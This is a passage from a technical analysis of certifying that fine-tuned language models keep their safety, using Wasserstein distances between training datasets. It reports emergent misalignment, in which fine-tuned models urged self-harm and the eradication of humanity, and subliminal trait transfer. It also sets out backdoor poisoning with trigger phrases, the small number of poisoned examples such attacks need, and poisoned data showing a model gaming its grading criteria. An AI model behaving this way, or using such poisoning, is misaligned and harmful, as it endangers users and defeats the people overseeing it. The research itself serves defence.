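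A simple embedding counts how often each word occurs in the prompt and answer together. By this measure, the refusal is at a cosine distance of 0.05 from the compliant answer and 0.27 from the other refusal, which is again the wrong order. Modern embeddings are less sensitive to wording, but the distances depend on which model produces the embeddings. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) takes them from the last layer of a safety-aligned model, which has learned to treat refusing and complying differently and so may separate the answers better. Even if it does, the way a model learns its embeddings doesn't limit how much two neighbouring examples can differ in their effect on safety, so the embeddings don't provide a value of L.

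### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, used embeddings to study the related question of whether safety training lasts longer when its data resemble the later fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-2 base models to follow instructions and mixed in safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. For each fine-tuning dataset, they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the same number of the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity as the cosine between the examples' final hidden states in a model without safety training.

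They then fine-tuned each model on 100 list-style examples from Alpaca, 100 harmful examples, about 52,000 Alpaca examples, or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the resulting unsafe rates, in per cent, for models with 5,000 safety examples.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, random | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, random | 13B, least similar |
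|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Harmful | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The model whose alignment data was more similar to the fine-tuning data was less safe in 15 of the 16 comparisons, including those with 1,000 safety examples. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when the two datasets overlap, the model fits the narrow fine-tuning data closely and loses what it learned from the alignment data. The median gap is fairly small, at about 4 points, which is comparable to the 5-point median difference that Cao and colleagues measured between training seeds. The 13B models with the least similar alignment data were already 5 to 6 points safer on average before fine-tuning, which accounts for much of their advantage.

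Hsiung and colleagues found that safety weakens when the fine-tuning data P are close to S, the alignment data from which the model learned to refuse. This is compatible with a certificate that covers only nearby datasets, because the retention claim concerns how close P is to P0, the reference fine-tuning data. If P0 is a set of mathematics problems, a file of polite refusals may be close to S and far from P0, while a new file of mathematics problems may be close to P0 and far from S.

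The triangle inequality connects the two quantities:

|W1(P, S) − W1(P0, S)| ≤ W1(P, P0) ≤ ρ.

The distance to the alignment data can therefore change by at most ρ within the ball. If similarity to S damages safety, a test of A(P0) already measures most of that damage, and a small shift can add only a little similarity. A provider could use Hsiung and colleagues' result to choose a starting model, and use the distance from P0 to decide which files the certificate covers.

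A further experiment shows how much a dataset's composition matters. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by embedding and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions. The unsafe rate rose from zero to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 examples that earlier researchers had picked for their similarity to harmful data. They attribute the rise to the narrowness of the cluster, which is a property of the whole set rather than of any single example. The Wasserstein distance does reflect narrowness, since a varied reference dataset is far from any one cluster, but φ describes an example's effect only when it is used alongside the reference data.

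### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that look unrelated to it, is the hardest finding to reconcile with content-based metrics. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which uses two copies of one model. A system prompt tells the first copy, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune the second copy, the student, on what remains. They never show the student the system prompt.

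*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models of an owl-loving teacher model named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer through code and written mathematical reasoning. A teacher fine-tuned to behave badly also passed on its misalignment through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

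Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect survives when the meaning of the training text is fixed. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, either with no system prompt or with one declaring love for a particular animal. They discarded any paraphrase that a judge model scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases of each kind. Compared with training on the neutral paraphrases, training on those written under the dolphin prompt raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and the eagle prompt raised the preference for eagles by 11.1 points. The effects for wolves and elephants were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

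The transfer was about as strong when the sentences contradicted the trait. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, so changes in meaning probably do not explain the result, although no human checked the paraphrases systematically.

Let w be the embedding distance between the neutral and the dolphin-loving files, and suppose that a safety behaviour could shift as much as the preference for dolphins did. Then L would have to be at least roughly 0.191/w. With a margin of 4 percentage points for the shift in data, the certified radius could be at most 0.04w/0.191, or about a fifth of w. A ball of that radius would be too small to contain a faithful paraphrase of the data at its centre. Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences,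 so the size of the effect on safety is unknown.

Subliminal learning happens only under fairly narrow conditions, however. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teacher and student must generally share a base model. Nief and colleagues found that in open-weight models the effect rises and then falls with LoRA rank, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappears with full fine-tuning. The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. One student was trained on data from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under the standard prompt for Qwen, the model actually used. A safety test with one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

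Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. This vector shifts both what the model writes about cats and unrelated outputs, such as numbers, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns a similar vector, and with it the preference. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's change along this vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. If the vector for an animal could not directly induce the preference in the original model, the preference did not pass to the student. Other models represent the same concepts differently, which would explain why the teacher and student have to match.

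The certificate fixes the training procedure, so a provider could choose one in which the effect is weak. Full fine-tuning would be such a choice, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments it damaged safety far more than LoRA did. The provider could also reject text written by the same base model, but this filter could miss existing data selected to transmit a bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data that agree with a prompted teacher, without generating any text. Blank and colleagues report that training on such a selection can give a student a bias absent from the full dataset.

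### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity, all in response to prompts unrelated to programming.

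*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect with 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The damage comes from the answers. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of these, on a control with the same prompts and aligned answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment. This is the same problem as with a refusal and a compliant answer, but the difference is harder to detect. One insecure answer in Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, checks web addresses against a pattern with unescaped dots, a flaw that a couple of backslashes would largely fix. Edit distance and most embeddings would place the flawed and corrected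 versions close together.

Small changes to the prompt can also change a training example's effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models did not become broadly misaligned if the prompt stated that the insecure code was for educational purposes. The answer is the same with or without that statement, so a metric that compares only answers would put the two examples at distance zero, despite their different effects.

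Format and length also change the outcome. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Across these and similar conversions, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The sound advice seemed to make the model immune to the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again.

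Li and colleagues provide some evidence for embeddings. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the centre got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

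The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues computed it from averages over groups of up to 20. The correlation between distance and harm also vanished when they paraphrased prompts, ranging from −0.23 to 0.07 across the three models they tested. A ground metric has to be reliable for such small changes, since a small ball consists mostly of datasets that differ by them. Li and colleagues also compared training data with test prompts, whereas a ground metric compares two training examples.

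Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Persona Features* supports the explanation that narrow harmful data strengthen a misaligned persona already present in the model. Li and colleagues object that models told to be evil in a system prompt misbehave without the pattern of distance seen after fine-tuning. They also found that the direction in activation space associated with misalignment differed between datasets. Removing a model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Domingues and colleagues list two further explanations, the intent implied by the data and the properties of training itself. They point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

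Emergent misalignment also affects the choice of safety test. Rao and colleagues found little of it on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, because the damage appears mostly in answers to ordinary questions. An unsafe rate that counts only responses to harmful requests could stay low even if the model gives dangerous advice in answer to ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions changes H, and therefore φ, so a metric that passes the test for one definition of safety may fail it for another.

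### Comparing training gradients

Since the effect of an example depends on how it changes the parameters, one can measure distance by that change. The gradient distance at parameters θ is

c(z, z') = ‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ; z')‖.

For one plain gradient step of size η, moving a unit of weight from z' to z shifts the new parameters by η times this distance. To first order, the unsafe rate therefore changes by at most η‖∇H(θ)‖ · c(z, z'), so the metric passes the test by construction, with L = η‖∇H(θ)‖. Two texts that look alike are far apart under this metric if they train the model differently.

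In the test case, the gradient with respect to each word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 for the target word. For the scores of "can't" and "can", the gradient is (−0.1, 0.1) for the refusal and (0.9, −0.9) for the compliant answer, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If H is the probability of "can", its gradient has length 0.1 × 0.9 × √2, or 0.127, at the start, so the two steps should lead to unsafe rates at most 18 points apart. The actual rates are 8.3% and 40.2%, almost 32 points apart. The bound fails because H becomes steeper as the probability of "can" approaches 50%. Using the maximum length of H's gradient, 0.354, gives a valid bound of 50 points.

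Gradient metrics make L small and easy to derive, but only at one set of parameters, and training changes the parameters at every step. To cover a whole run, c would have to be the largest gradient difference at any parameters the run might reach, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model. The distances also depend on the starting model, so a provider that changes it has to measure them all again.

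Gradient distance can also be too conservative. At the first word of the answer, "I" and "Sorry" also give gradients 1.41 apart, although both begin a refusal. A provider could count only the part of the difference along ∇H, which would bring the two refusals closer together but make the metric depend even more on a direction that changes during training.

Experiments suggest that gradients contain real information about safety. Paulo and colleagues estimated the influence of each training example with the formula

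influence(z) = −∇H(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z),

where H here measures misaligned behaviour and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result averages 12 training runs. A safety classifier had marked all of the training examples as unsafe, so examples with the same label can differ considerably in their effect.

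Estimating K takes a great deal of compute, so for most models Paulo and colleagues used the cosine between gradients instead, which ranked examples almost as well. A certificate cannot use the cosine, because it ignores length. Two examples whose gradients point in the same direction would be at distance zero even if one gradient were ten times as long as the other. Storing the gradients is also difficult, since with 20 million trainable LoRA parameters, those of 10,000 examples would fill 800 gigabytes. Paulo and colleagues therefore compressed the gradients for each part of the model to 256 random combinations. Influence scores from one model helped to filter data for other models, but less well than those models' own scores.

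Gradient scores taken at one point in training can also mislead. Guo and colleagues' Alpaca subsets had low conflict scores but still broke safety. The optimiser matters too. Blank and colleagues found that the signal behind subliminal learning is a small but consistent part of the gradient. Plain gradient descent missed it because a few very large gradients dominated each step, while Adam, the usual optimiser, picked it up because it rescales each parameter's step. (They mention a concurrent study in which plain gradient descent did work after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result.) A distance between raw gradients would therefore give too little weight to the differences that Adam amplifies, so the metric has to compare the steps that the chosen optimiser would take.

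### Mixed costs and forbidden moves

A provider can also build a cost from several parts:

c(z, z') = a · d(x, x') + b · e(y, y') + M · [s(z) ≠ s(z')].

Here d compares the prompts, e compares the answers, and s is a label, such as whether the answer complies with a harmful request. The last bracket is 1 if the labels differ. The weights a and b let the provider count a change in the answer more heavily than a change in the prompt, but the educational-purposes result shows that a should not be zero.

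If M is infinite, moving any weight from one label to another makes the distance infinite, so every dataset in the ball has the same share of each label as the reference data. If the reference data contains no compliance with harmful requests, a single such example puts a dataset outside the ball. A finite M can allow a few. With M = 100 and 1,000 examples, each harmful example adds at least 0.1 to the distance, so a ball of radius 0.5 allows at most five.

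This handles the test case correctly, placing the refusal infinitely far from the compliant answer, however similar the wording, and at a modest distance from the other refusal. Labels can also record features that content metrics miss, such as whether an answer is code or advice, or which model wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of data as a defence against subliminal learning, and the metric could include this by putting examples with different origins at infinite distance.

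Labels are only as reliable as whatever assigns them. If a classifier overlooks a harmful example, the infinite cost never applies, and the example can enter the ball based on its wording distance alone. A label for harmful content also wouldn't exclude Alpaca, which weakens safety without containing harmful requests. Paulo and colleagues found that examples with the same label can have quite different effects, so the provider still needs d and e to pass the test within each label. A fine-tuning service has both the model and the customer's file, so it could replace d and e with a single gradient distance within each label and use the labels to block moves it already knows to be dangerous.

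## Setting the radius and checking that a dataset lies inside it

Once a provider has a ground metric, it must choose ρ, the radius of the transport ball. A larger ball covers more of the files customers might upload, but makes the retention claim harder to prove and more likely to be false. The provider can derive ρ from the number of examples an attacker might change, from the distances between datasets it has already seen, or from the error in estimating the reference distribution. These values can differ by a factor of 10 or more.

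### Converting altered examples into a distance

Suppose someone changes k of the N examples in the reference file and moves each by a distance d. One valid transport plan leaves the other examples in place and moves a share k/N of the weight by d, so

W1 = kd/N and W2 = √(kd²/N) = d√(k/N).

These values are exact if every new example is at least d away from every reference example. Otherwise a plan with a smaller value may exist, and the formulas give upper bounds.

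Another option is the W∞ distance, which is the shortest that the longest move in a plan can be. Here it equals d, no matter how few examples change. The table compares the three distances for a file of 10,000 examples.

| Change to the file | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples move by 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 example moves by 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Every example moves by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

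A W1 ball of radius 0.01 contains all three altered files. A W2 ball of that radius contains the file with small edits throughout, but lets only one example move by 1. A W∞ ball of that radius lets no example move by 1.

Since W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞, a proof for a W1 ball also covers the W2 and W∞ balls of the same radius. W∞ suits a provider that expects only light edits, such as corrected spelling, but it is a poor choice for new data because one unusual example determines the distance. W2 is a compromise for a provider that worries about a few large changes.

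### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

To set the radius from a threat, the provider needs to know how many examples an attacker would have to change. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this number hardly depends on the size of the dataset. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

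The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. For files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In a formula they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows roughly as log log N, where N is the number of examples in the file. This rises by only about a quarter over the range tested. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

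*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% for one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% for another as the file grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

If 50 examples at distance 1 are enough for an attack, the poisoned file gets closer to the reference as N grows.

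| File size N | Poisoned share | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 1 |

The ball's radius must be below the value in the table to exclude the poisoned file. Each tenfold increase in N lowers this limit by a factor of 10 for W1 and about 3 for W2.

This depends on the length of training, however. Souly and colleagues trained for one epoch, so larger files got more optimiser steps, whereas the retention claim fixes the number of steps. If the provider always trains for 10,000 steps with one example per step, it will use only a tenth of a 100,000-example file. An attacker would then have to plant about 500 poisoned examples for 50 to be used in training. The W1 distance would be 0.005, the same as for the 10,000-example file. But a provider that receives more data usually wants to train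 on all of it, and the longer training would require a smaller radius.

The learning rate and the order of the examples also affect whether poisoning works. With a file of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. In Llama, poisoned examples at the start of the file mostly failed because the harmless training after them removed the backdoor. This is another reason to sort and shuffle each file in a standard way.

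Some kinds of damage do depend on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text used to train models from scratch and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The decline approximately followed a power law in the corrupted share. An unsafe rate might behave more like this when measured on ordinary prompts, but it would behave like a backdoor when measured on prompts with the trigger.

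### When a closer dataset is more harmful

It would be convenient if datasets became steadily less harmful as they approached the reference. Let Q be a poisoned dataset and mix it with the reference in the proportion t, so that P_t = (1 − t)P0 + tQ. The average of any function then changes by t times as much as it does between P0 and Q, so by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem

W1(P_t, P0) = t · W1(Q, P0).

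Diluting the poison brings the dataset proportionally closer to the reference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that dilution can also strengthen the attack. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, mixed with lists that the original model had written for other users. Each mixture contained 30,000 lists and no German.

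The fine-tuned model never answered in German when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned. When 30% were poisoned, it answered in German on 58.7% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned lists cannot tell whether the German goes with the name or with the number task. When clean lists are mixed in, they show the task without the name, so the model learns to associate German with the name.

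They found the same effect with a safety behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Training on these examples alone led to misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the figure was 15.7%. Both training sets had 970 examples, so longer training does not explain the difference.

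A provider therefore cannot set ρ by testing a few datasets at the edge of the ball and assuming that every dataset inside it is safe. Dilution does not always help an attacker, however. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a universal backdoor. In their experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour.

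### Using distances between past datasets

A provider that mainly wants to cover its customers' ordinary data can set ρ using the distances of past uploads from P0. Suppose it has 19 past uploads and sets ρ to the largest distance. If the next upload comes from the same process, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of falling outside the ball. If customers' habits change, the chance may be much higher. This would make the certificate less useful but not false, because the provider still measures each upload and can refuse those outside the ball.

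Such changes can be large. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. It used MAUVE, a score based on how two sets of embeddings spread over the same clusters. A score of 1 means the sets look alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. The average was 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between regions. Scores also fell as the time between samples grew.

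The result depends on the measure, as it does with ground metrics. Perplexity, which measures how well a model fine-tuned on one set predicts the other, barely distinguished the shifted samples from the random ones. MAUVE is not a transport distance, and Seegmiller and Preum compared only prompts, so a provider cannot take ρ from their figures. But it could copy their design by measuring the Wasserstein distance between its own files from different months, customers and regions, with random splits as a baseline.

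A radius chosen in this way will probably be too large to exclude an attack. Suppose ordinary uploads of 10,000 examples are typically at a W1 distance of 0.3 from the reference. A ball of that radius also contains files in which 3,000 examples have each moved a distance of 1, and 50 poisoned examples may be enough for a backdoor. To exclude a file with 50 poisoned examples, the ground metric would have to place each one more than 60 from the example it replaced. Under W2 with the same radius, a distance of just over 4 would be enough, but ordinary uploads would also be further from the reference. The infinite transport cost for forbidden moves would solve the problem, but only if the provider can recognise a poisoned example.

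### Estimating the reference distribution

If P0 is one particular file, the provider knows it exactly. But often the file is a sample from a source, such as all the support conversations a company might collect, and the provider wants a ball around the source. The radius then has to allow for the distance between the sample and the source.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved bounds on this distance. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates their theorem for each number of dimensions. For W1 and n sampled examples, the average error is at most a constant times

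- n^(−1/2) in one dimension
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) in two dimensions
- n^(−1/m) in m dimensions, for m of 3 or more.

The data must not contain extreme values too often. Weed and Bach (2017) showed in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that n^(−1/m) is the actual rate for m-dimensional data, so a better proof would not improve it.

If n points are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, each accounts for a volume of 1/n, which is a small cube with sides of length n^(−1/m). A new example from the source will typically be about that far from the nearest sampled one, which is where the rate comes from. In many dimensions, even a cube with a tiny volume has long sides, an effect called the statistical curse of dimension. The table gives n^(−1/m) without the constant.

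| Sampled examples n | m = 10 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.991 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.986 |

Reducing the error to 0.01, which is the W1 distance for 100 changed examples in 10,000, would take 10^20 examples in 10 dimensions and 10^2000 in 1,000 dimensions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which studies models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on, has the same problem. In m dimensions, the number of examples its guarantee requires at each retraining grows as the m-th power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error in 10 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data.

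The relevant dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. For example, 1,000-number embeddings that lie on a smooth 10-dimensional surface would have the rate for m = 10. This helps a provider with narrow data, but an error of 0.4 would still be 40 times the threat radius of 0.01. Changing to W2 or W∞ does not avoid the problem. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) gives the same n^(−1/m) rate for all these distances when the data are spread fairly evenly over a space that wraps around at its edges.

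### Smaller radii for bounding a loss

Distributionally robust optimisation often needs a much smaller radius. It usually aims to ensure that a model's worst expected loss over the ball is at least as high as its true expected loss. A ball large enough to contain the source achieves this, but its radius must be about n^(−1/m) for n examples in m dimensions. Gao proved that, under suitable conditions, a radius of about 1/√n is enough for every model in a given class, apart from an error of order 1/n. With 10,000 examples in 10 dimensions, this reduces the radius from about 0.4 to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

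The smaller radius works because the average of one fixed loss over n examples has a sampling error of about 1/√n in any number of dimensions. The worst expected loss within a ball of radius ρ around the sample can exceed the sample average by up to ρ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, so a ρ of about 1/√n can compensate for that error. The W1 distance between the sample and the true distribution is much larger because it takes the largest difference over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In many dimensions, some of these functions are low at every sampled point and high in the gaps between them.

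Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remaining error for smooth losses on a bounded, convex space of examples. They also showed that if the sampling error requires a radius ρ_n, a W2 ball of radius ρ around the sample protects against shifts of up to √(ρ(ρ − ρ_n)) from the source. With ρ = 0.1 and ρ_n = 0.01, that is about 0.095. They also identified a critical radius at which an opponent could move every example to the point where some model's loss is highest. Beyond that radius, the worst expected loss for that model no longer depends on the data.

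None of this shows that a submitted dataset lies in the ball. In the 10-dimensional case, the source is about 0.4 from the sample, well outside a ball of radius 0.01. Gao's bound still holds because it compares only the averages of particular losses. The retention claim covers only datasets inside the ball, and H(A(P)) is not an average of such losses. A provider could use the smaller radius only with a separate proof that the data's relevant effects on training are also averages of a limited class of functions.

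### Computing the distance to an uploaded file

To check an upload, the provider computes a distance matrix C, where C_ij is the distance from reference example i to uploaded example j, and looks for the transport plan with the smallest average distance. With 10,000 examples in each file, C has 100 million entries and takes up 400 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry. The number of operations in exact methods typically grows at least as the cube of the number of examples, which gives about 10^12 here.

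Sinkhorn's algorithm is a faster approximation. It adds an entropy term that favours spreading the weight over many moves:

minimise over plans π of Σ π_ij C_ij + ε Σ π_ij log π_ij.

The number ε controls the amount of smoothing. The best plan has the form π_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, where K_ij = exp(−C_ij/ε). The algorithm starts with every v_j equal to 1. It sets each u_i so that row i has the correct total weight, then sets each v_j so that column j does, and repeats both steps until all the totals are nearly correct. For two files of 10,000 examples, one round takes about 200 million multiplications, which a graphics card can do in well under a second.

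The smoothing makes datasets look further apart than they are. Suppose two identical files each contain two examples, at distance 1 from each other. The true distance between the files is zero, but the smoothed plan moves some weight between the two examples, which gives a computed distance of 1/(1 + e^(1/ε)). This is 0.27 for ε = 1, 0.12 for ε = 0.5 and 0.00005 for ε = 0.1. A smaller ε therefore gives a more accurate answer, but the algorithm needs more rounds and has to work with logarithms, because the entries of K become too small for ordinary arithmetic.

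This bias is in the safe direction for a certificate, because the smoothed plan is still a valid transport plan once its row and column totals are exact, so its cost Σ π_ij C_ij cannot be lower than W1. If that cost is at most ρ, the file is in the ball. The provider should leave out the entropy term, which is negative and could make the result too low. A common correction subtracts each file's smoothed distance to itself, so that identical files have distance zero. The corrected value can also fall below the true distance, so the provider should not use it to admit a file.

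Comparing random samples of large files instead of the full files can overstate the distance, because two samples from the same distribution are almost never identical. Suppose a source produces two kinds of example equally often, at distance 1 from each other. If one sample of 100 has 53 of the first kind and another has 47, the distance between the samples is 0.06. With embeddings, where almost every example is different, the distance can be much larger. Subtracting the typical distance between two samples of P0 would give a more realistic estimate, but the result would no longer be an upper bound. Samples can also miss an attack. If 50 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

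With two files of 100,000 examples, a provider can avoid sampling by splitting each into 10 blocks of 10,000, pairing each reference block with an uploaded block, and finding a plan for each pair. Together, the 10 plans form a valid plan for the whole files, so their average cost is an upper bound on W1. The cost matrices have a billion entries in total instead of 10 billion, and the provider needs to store only one matrix at a time.

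If the upper bound exceeds ρ, the file may still be inside the ball. For any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the difference between its averages over the two files is a lower bound on W1. If this lower bound exceeds ρ, the file is outside the ball. If ρ lies between the two bounds, the provider can use larger blocks or a smaller ε, or treat the file as outside.

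## Bounding how far the trained model moves when the data shift

A provider can build Δ(ρ), the limit on the rise in the unsafe rate within the ball, from a limit on how far the parameters can move when the data shift and a limit on how much the unsafe rate can change when the parameters move. A short proof gives a good limit on the parameter movement if the training loss is bowl-shaped, but a language model's loss is not. Every known workaround either shrinks the radius, restricts what the model can learn, or leaves an error that is hard to bound.

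### Strongly convex losses

Suppose that training on P finds the parameters θ(P) that minimise the average loss F_P(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; z)], and that the loss has two properties:

- It is γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖² in every direction.
- Its gradient is β-Lipschitz in the example, so that ‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ; z')‖ ≤ β · c(z, z') for all θ, z and z'.

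Then

‖θ(P) − θ(P0)‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W1(P, P0).

Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of this for models whose predictions change the data they are later retrained on. In their theorem, two models at distance d lead to datasets at most εd apart, and retraining on those datasets gives new models at most ε(β/γ)d apart. The proof uses εd only as an upper bound on the distance between the datasets, so W1(P, P0) can replace it.

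To follow the proof, write v = θ(P) − θ(P0). Because F_P is strongly convex, it lies above its tangent at θ(P0):

F_P(θ(P)) ≥ F_P(θ(P0)) + v · ∇F_P(θ(P0)) + (γ/2)‖v‖².

At θ(P), the minimum of F_P, the tangent is flat, so

F_P(θ(P0)) ≥ F_P(θ(P)) + (γ/2)‖v‖².

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

γ‖v‖² ≤ −v · ∇F_P(θ(P0)).

Since θ(P0) minimises F_P0, the gradient of F_P0 there is zero, and we can add it to the right-hand side without changing anything:

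γ‖v‖² ≤ v · ∇F_P0(θ(P0)) − v · ∇F_P(θ(P0)).

The right-hand side is now the difference between the averages of f(z) = v · ∇ℓ(θ(P0); z) over P0 and P. Moving an example by a distance c changes its gradient by at most βc, and therefore f by at most β‖v‖c. By the Lipschitz inequality for W1, the two averages differ by at most β‖v‖ · W1(P, P0). Dividing both sides by γ‖v‖ gives the result.

The trained model depends on P in a complicated way, but an inequality about averages is enough because the proof compares the two datasets at the same parameters, θ(P0).

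No better bound follows from β and γ alone. With the squared loss (y − θ)², the best θ is the average of the y values, and β and γ both equal 2, so the average moves by at most W1. This is the certificate for the earlier toy model, and the average moves by exactly W1 if every value shifts in the same direction. Perdomo and colleagues use the same loss to show that their theorem is tight.

They also show why ordinary convexity is not enough to bound how far the model moves. If the loss is yθ and θ must lie between −1 and 1, the best θ is −1 when every y is 0.001 and 1 when every y is −0.001. The datasets are only 0.002 apart, but the models are at opposite ends of the range.

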